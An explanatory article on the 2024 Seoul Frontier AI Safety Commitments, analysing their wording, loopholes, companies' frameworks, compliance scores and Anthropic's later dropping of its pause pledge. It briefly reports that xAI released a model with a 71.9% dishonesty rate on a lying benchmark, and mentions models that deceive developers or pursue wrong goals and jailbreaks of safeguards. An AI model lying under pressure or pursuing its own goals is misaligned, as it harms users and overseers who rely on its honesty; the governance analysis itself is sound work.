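# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the debate over voluntary self-governance

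## What did the companies promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about how companies build and release their most capable AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the first day of an international summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models, before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each also promised, as a last resort, not to build or release a model if it could not reduce the risks enough. This arrangement is a form of voluntary self-governance, in which companies write their own safety rules, apply them and judge the results, and face no legal penalty for breaking them.

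### Bletchley Park and the if-then idea

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. At Bletchley, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that developers of the most advanced AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). A week earlier Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, had said that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". In the same speech he declined to rush into regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

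His government asked the companies for their safety policies. It suggested a practice called responsible capability scaling in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, an announcement of 27 October 2023. A developer would state in advance which risks it will watch for, whom it will notify, and at what level of dangerous ability it would slow or pause its work. Six companies published policies that day. Some people at Bletchley already thought that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

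Responsible capability scaling rests on what is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, describes the pattern in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal is political, because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can both accept the rule. The sceptic expects it to require little more than some testing.

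Three of the sixteen companies had policies of this sort before Seoul, and Ritchie and colleagues name all three as inspirations for the commitments. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the company's promise to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its technical progress got ahead of its safety procedures. OpenAI's policy, published that December, ranked dangerous abilities from "low" to "critical". The company would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would not further develop a model that still scored "critical". Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). This was the loosest of the three, since the company would choose safeguards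 case by case and, if they were not ready in time, would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols".

### The signatories

| Home country | Agreed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
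| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The British government emphasised the signatories' geographic spread. Its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, opened with the firms from China and the Emirates. But Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company on the first list, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the rest of the Chinese industry "conspicuously absent". The four later signatories appeared on the government's page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported them the same day. They did not include DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose free model had just driven down Nvidia's share price. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced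 models, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which would fit on two or three printed pages. The text has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes". They concern only frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

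Five of the eight paragraphs fall under Outcome 1, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during its training. They should consider foreseeable misuse, how well their safeguards work and, where appropriate, outside evaluations.

Under Paragraph II, each company sets its own risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also monitors how close its models come to them. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, explain how it arrived at the thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them.

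The companies may choose what a threshold measures. Most have preferred capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as predefined abilities at which a developer needs additional safety measures. A model's abilities are easier to test than the harm it will do in the world. A threshold for risk proper needs an estimate of that harm, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each route by which people might misuse a model as

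$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the expected harm when one does. The risk that AI adds is the difference between this figure with the model in the world and without it, summed over all the routes. A capability test bears mostly on *P*. It gives little idea of how many people will try.

In Paragraph III, the companies promise to explain how they will choose and implement mitigations, the measures that lower a risk. Examples include filtering a model's answers and better protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safety training.

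In Paragraph IV, the companies promise to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks reach a threshold. They will continue developing and deploying it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where residual risks are those that remain once the mitigations are working. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigations can keep its risks below the thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework, published four days earlier, had offered an alternative to stopping, but the Seoul commitments do not.

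In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments and to contribute to emerging standards and science. In paragraph VI, the only one under Outcome 2 (accountability), they promise to follow the first five paragraphs and to assign the staff, responsibilities and resources to do so.

Outcome 3 is transparency. Under paragraph VII, the companies report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree that outweighs the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's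 adherence to it. A company could satisfy this paragraph by saying that none of them do.

The preamble contains a separate list of eight "best practices", which the companies affirm without a deadline:

- red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- working toward information sharing;
- security against intruders and disloyal insiders, to protect unreleased weights;
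- incentives for third parties to find and report flaws;
- ways for users to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated;
- public reports on what a model can do, where it falls short and what it is suitable for (companies usually do this in a model card, a document they publish alongside the model, or a longer "system card");
- research on the risks to society;
- using frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges.

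### An invented case

Suppose a company called Norvane has published a framework with a threshold for biological weapons, under which no model may give a person without scientific training a substantial chance of making one. Norvane may have consulted its government first, but it chose the wording itself, including the word "substantial". It now has a new model with far more knowledge of biology than its last one.

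Paragraph I calls for an assessment. In the ideal test Karnofsky describes, one group of determined novices gets the model, a second group does not, and evaluators see which group gets further. Nobody can run that experiment with a real weapon. Some evaluators approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks, but this is slow and expensive, so in 2024 most companies used question-and-answer tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe. Norvane's model passes, but that is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because it may only have memorised similar questions. Tests can also understate the danger, since a model that looks harmless may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools. Norvane decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and whether any outsider should repeat the tests.

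The next question, under paragraph II, is whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the answer may well be uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers said in 2025 they could not rule out that further testing would put their new models over a threshold. A cautious firm would treat an uncertain result as a breach, but the commitments do not require it to. Norvane might also point out that a competitor already sells a model with the same ability, and count only the marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Paragraph II refers to the risks "posed by a model or system" and does not specify whether to count all of that risk or only the marginal part, so Norvane can choose.

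If Norvane treats the threshold as crossed, then under paragraph III it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers and tightens security around the weights. A red team might then spend some weeks trying to get past the safeguards and succeed a few times. Norvane picks the team and decides how many successes are too many.

The remaining step, under paragraph IV, is for Norvane to assess whether the residual risk is below its threshold. It has very little evidence from which to calculate that risk. When Anterola and colleagues applied their model to biological risk, they found too little evidence to support any numerical estimate. Norvane's assessment will therefore be a judgement, made by people whose employer is waiting to release a product. If they find the risk too high, they can add safeguards and reassess. The commitment to halt takes effect only if Norvane concludes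 that no safeguards would be sufficient, and no one else has the power to reach that conclusion for it.

### The room in the wording

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and its first use probably matters most. The companies firmly promise to assess risks before release, but each company decides whether assessment before and during training is appropriate. The commitment to halt covers development as well as deployment, but a company that runs no tests during training cannot know that it should stop.

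The words "if they assess" in paragraph IV have a similar effect. A company that releases a dangerous model has kept its word if it sincerely believed the model was safe. The exception for commercial information also depends on the company's own judgment, since only the company sees what it withholds. The definition of frontier AI changes as the field advances. Read literally, it exempts a developer whose best model is a few months behind the leaders, however dangerous that model may be.

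In the preamble, the companies reserve the right to let their approaches "evolve" with the science, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. Read charitably, this allows them to improve testing methods and safeguards. It could also allow a company to revise even its promise to stop, because the preamble describes the approaches as those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" and the halt commitment is in paragraph IV. Some companies did later loosen that promise.

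There are reasons to give companies this much discretion. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that no universal standard exists for an acceptable level of risk, which is why each developer sets its own. Tests for dangerous abilities were new in 2024, and a text that prescribed the methods used that spring would have become outdated. The duty to publish reasons also has some value, because a company that changed its framework without public explanation would clearly be in breach. But these points don't justify making each company the only judge of its own results.

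The commitments do not provide for anyone to monitor compliance. The two governments announced them, and the UK Government keeps the list of signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but neither government took on a duty to check what the companies do. There was already some reason to want such checks, because four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, and by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The commitments also contain no penalty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's press release and added that regulation would have to accompany them.

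The companies also did not agree on a common threshold. On 22 May, the day after their announcement, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) to work on identifying shared thresholds, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still found no common minimum. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depended on the additional harm a model would cause and OpenAI's on what the model could do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of its framework had put off setting one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

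## Have the companies kept their promises?

Since neither government took responsibility for checking, campaign groups, researchers and journalists have done it, mostly using what the companies publish. They have applied three tests, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. Some checked which companies had published a safety framework. Others checked whether the frameworks contained what the companies had promised, and a few compared a framework with what its company did when it had a model ready to sell.

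### Who published a framework

The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the sixteen original signatories. Ten had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company, though it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

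METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, gives a more favorable count than the tally in which ten of the sixteen original signatories failed. In December 2025 it listed twelve companies, of which ten were original signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI) and two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later.

Both are right. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the tracker found six companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part, and six had fallen short. The four that met them in part had presumably published something, which is enough for METR's list, but the Midas Project counted them as failures because parts were missing. Meta and xAI were probably two of the four, since the Midas Project names both among the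 ten failures and METR lists a document from each.

METR had already counted twelve in March 2025, so the number did not change over the next nine months. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The same six companies appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who were still updating it in March 2026.

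Mistral has at least defended its general approach. After the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risks, gave it a failing grade in July 2026, the company replied that such ratings penalise open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). This does not explain the missing framework, though it may be a fair complaint about the rating. The Seoul text does not exempt open models, and Meta wrote a framework even though it also gave away its models' weights.

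Sources disagree about whether Zhipu has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) lists the company, under its newer name Z.ai, as having published one and begun to implement it. However, some entries in the report's indicator on the Seoul commitments rest on companies' answers to a survey. METR and Stelling and colleagues both catalogued actual documents and found none from Zhipu, so their account is more likely to be correct.

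None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published what it promised in Seoul, but Chinese companies have made other promises at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes safety commitments that seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covers the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for others to adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The framework is close to what the Seoul text calls for, but it does not bind any of the three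 Seoul signatories.

xAI met the deadline on the day, with a draft. The document that xAI (2025) posted on 10 February was to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered nothing the company was selling or building. xAI planned an updated version within three months. On 13 May Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported that the date had passed without one. The final version is dated 20 August, more than six months after the summit.

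### What the frameworks contain

A simple test of the halt commitment in paragraph IV is whether each framework has conditions for halting both development and deployment. When METR compared the twelve texts in December 2025, it found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had both. Cohere's had neither, and it had no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Six of the twenty Seoul signatories had therefore written the halt commitment into their frameworks.

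METR recorded only whether an element was present. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, also scored how fully each framework dealt with it. They rated each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four areas and another did the fourth. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

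Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
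|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Mitigations | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could copy the risk committees and auditors that banks and airlines have long had. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have simply not adopted these existing practices. For thresholds, even the combined score is low, possibly because there are no good methods to copy yet.

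Most companies set their thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI went further than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not state what chance of such harm it would accept. No company gave both a severity and a probability. Without both, an outsider cannot tell whether residual risk is below the threshold, and paragraph IV depends on that comparison.

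Stelling and colleagues also found no measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. This seems slightly harsh on xAI, whose August framework does set a measurable limit, though a debatable one. Under that framework, xAI would release a system only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry (xAI, 2025).

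Many companies also wrote "may" or "as appropriate" where a firm promise would need "will", including for decisions to pause. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it concluded that running the system would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI's leadership could accept residual risks, and could decide without the advisory group that reviews them. Anthropic left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

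That officer was the only dedicated risk executive that any of the twelve companies described in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write reports without interference. G42 did commit to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic committed to roughly annual outside reviews, but the reviewers would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

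Only some of these low scores reflect broken promises. In Seoul the companies agreed to assign responsibilities and resources, but said nothing about auditors or risk officers, so a company that scored zero for internal audit fell short of banking standards without breaking a Seoul commitment. The companies did promise halting conditions, so leaving those out does break a commitment. The study also has limits, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored documents, so a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one that writes well. They checked whether a framework had a process, but not whether the process would work. Scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

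SaferAI's emphasis on text probably explains why it scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. But the general picture doesn't depend on SaferAI's criteria. The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in December 2025 and gave none of them better than a C+ for its safety framework.

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both rewrites lowered their scores. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Its draft had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat, but the final version says only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that would oversee its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also removed a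 figure from one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, which had given a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If they are right, this is stronger evidence of a breach than most of the low scores, because the Seoul preamble allowed companies to make revisions only if they gave reasons. By contrast, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, in February 2026, it explained why at length.

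### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, while advertising that it led on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that the card was "forthcoming". A week later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google still had not published it. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

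On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI, an activist group, published their letter. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, quotes Google's reply that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, the Seoul ones included. (The article dates the Seoul summit to February 2024; it took place in May.)

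Whether Google broke its word depends on which part of the text one applies. The preamble lists public reporting on a model's capabilities and limits among its best practices, and paragraph VII adds a duty to be open about how the company carries out its commitments. Neither sets a deadline. Google's defenders pointed this out, and some preferred a report a month after release because a launch-day deadline would push evaluators to rush. Critics answered that anyone who hears a company promise a safety report will expect it when the public gets the model. Most people would understand the promise that way, though the written commitments don't require it.

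Paragraph I sets a deadline: companies must assess risks before deployment. Google said it had tested the model before release. Some critics inferred from the late and sparse model card that the testing had also been limited. That is possible, but a slow approval process would cause the same delay.

There was also a dispute over the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Google told Fortune that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" as part of their development. It told Time that the institute had received the model only after the March release. Both statements can be true only if development continues after public release. Google had labelled the March version a "preview", which may be why the lawmakers asked it to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. They also asked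 for a fixed timetable for safety reports, the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests.

An outside test loses much of its purpose when testers get access too late to affect the decision to release. But late access doesn't clearly violate paragraph I, which commits companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

Google did worst on paragraph VIII, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks. In April, Fortune asked whether the British or American government institute had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer. The promise is so loose that Google could have kept it by replying that neither had. Google might still argue that the paragraph requires a general account and not one for every model, and the text does not rule that out.

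Other companies did no better that year, and at least one did worse. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI published its card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after the launch, and announced that GPT-4.1 would get no safety report because it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul definition leaves a gap here, because OpenAI had stronger models on sale and GPT-4.1 therefore arguably fell outside the commitments. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released Grok 4 in July with no system card. British lawmakers had a particular reason to choose Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

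### Companies and their own rules

Releasing a model that crosses a threshold the company itself set is more serious than a reporting failure such as a late model card. xAI is the clearest case of a company doing this.

Under the honesty criterion in its August framework, xAI would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9% (Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). The company explained that the model was for coding and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant. But the criterion has no exception for coding models, as the online post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably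 a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding agents do.

The limit was not very strict. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking met it with a score of 49%. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded capability thresholds in the February draft, and that the August version no longer contained those thresholds. The draft did not apply to models already in development, so xAI may not have broken a rule. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute nevertheless recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey response.

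Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes two less clear-cut cases from February 2026. Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for harder problems, and it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google evaluates a model again after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then said that Google had done additional evaluations and judged the update safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If Google did the extra evaluations, it may have kept to its framework, but it had published nothing that would let anyone check.

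The other case is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity. For models with that rating, OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself pursuing the wrong goals. OpenAI conceded in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test for. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. Nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release, so OpenAI followed its own interpretation.

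## What became of the promise to stop?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the six signatories that wrote the halt commitment into their frameworks. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had concluded that all four had weakened or dropped it. Anthropic has published its old wording, its new wording and a long defence of the change, so its case is the easiest to examine.

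### Four ways to promise a halt

Even in 2025 the four companies had not promised quite the same thing.

| Company | When it would stop | What a competitor's conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | It would not "train or deploy" a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | It might lower the safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
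| OpenAI (April 2025) | It would "halt further development" of a model at its "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards | It could lower the safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (May 2024 and February 2025) | It would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols" | Its use of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |
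| Meta (February 2025) | It would "stop development" if a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk | No explicit clause |

Three of the four had reserved a right to do less if others did less, an exception not found in paragraph IV of the Seoul text. OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before using the exception, it would have to confirm what a competitor had done, announce its own change, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. Meta had no such clause, but its use of the word "uniquely" could have a similar effect, since an ability that another company's model already offers is not unique.

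### Anthropic's old policy and its footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to contain the company's promise to stop. It relied on numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next level. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed level 3, which meant strong defences against misuse and against theft of its weights by non-state attackers.

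If Anthropic could not meet level 3 in time, it would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if security was the problem. It would also pause training of any model that had become as capable as one needing level 3 security, until that security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely. Training would pause only for inadequate security, so weak filters could have delayed a release but not the training.

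Under an escape clause in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own marginal contribution to the risk would by then be small. If it did lower the safeguards, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

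In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, five months after Seoul. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments were conditional in principle. Many readers had understood the pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

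### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise not to train or deploy and the procedure for pausing. It also stopped specifying safety levels for models well beyond the current ones. Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever competitors did.

For more capable models, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish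 the results. It adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

Two new documents are meant to make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives the company's estimate of the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally, and its reasons for continuing. If marginal risk plays a major role in those reasons, Anthropic must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must then approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model able to automate research on that scale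 and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions.

Anthropic would still delay a model of that kind in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, it would wait until it could match them. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, though this is probably the most likely situation and the one in which a promise would matter most.

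Later versions did not restore the promise. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, retains the new wording that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This indicates what the company intends but does not commit it to anything. The revisions strengthened oversight slightly, since the trust can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

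### The collective action argument

Anthropic first argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. Suppose five companies sell models that could each help an attacker make the same weapon. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another, and the danger hardly changes. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, even if the total risk is intolerable. Only a joint withdrawal would help, so Anthropic calls this a collective action problem.

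Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make matters worse. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

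The old thresholds also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The evidence was often unclear enough to make this possible. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, which left the real risk uncertain. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

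Anthropic says it applied the safeguards in these cases as a precaution. But its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Some of the safeguards for later models might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

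The argument about competitors supports an exception for a race against careless rivals, which the old footnote already provided, but it does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the normal rule as well. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

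Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy to keeping the pledge and relying on the footnote. Relying on the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. That temptation remains because Anthropic can still justify a release by marginal risk, but it must now make the argument in a published report and get it past the board and the trust. Marginal risk has a deeper problem as a test for stopping, because all five companies in the example would pass it and none would ever stop.

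### What the change cost

Williams and Freund mainly worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a public pledge to pause. They also point out that a pause would have served as an alarm, since a company that halts its own product at great expense gives the public good reason to believe the danger is real. This might have prompted governments or competitors to act. They doubt that Anthropic would achieve the same effect by calling a risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifying the release anyway. This seems right, and it is awkward for Anthropic, which itself argues that only joint action will work.

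The change has also lost Anthropic some trust. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher about this than Williams and Freund, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on "when making important decisions". The footnote only partly answers him, because careful readers could have learned from it that Anthropic might lower its safeguards in one situation, but not that the company would drop the general rule before that situation arose.

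Many other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will cite its example to justify weakening their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

Their verdict is nonetheless mixed. They disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it, particularly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent. The loss of the commitment to pause troubled them less than it did others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to do so. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to keep a commitment it will not follow. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, and could press harder for regulation. They think whether the change does more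 good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

Anthropic has carried out at least some of it. It published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met one of its goals in October, three months early. The goal was to have an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined.

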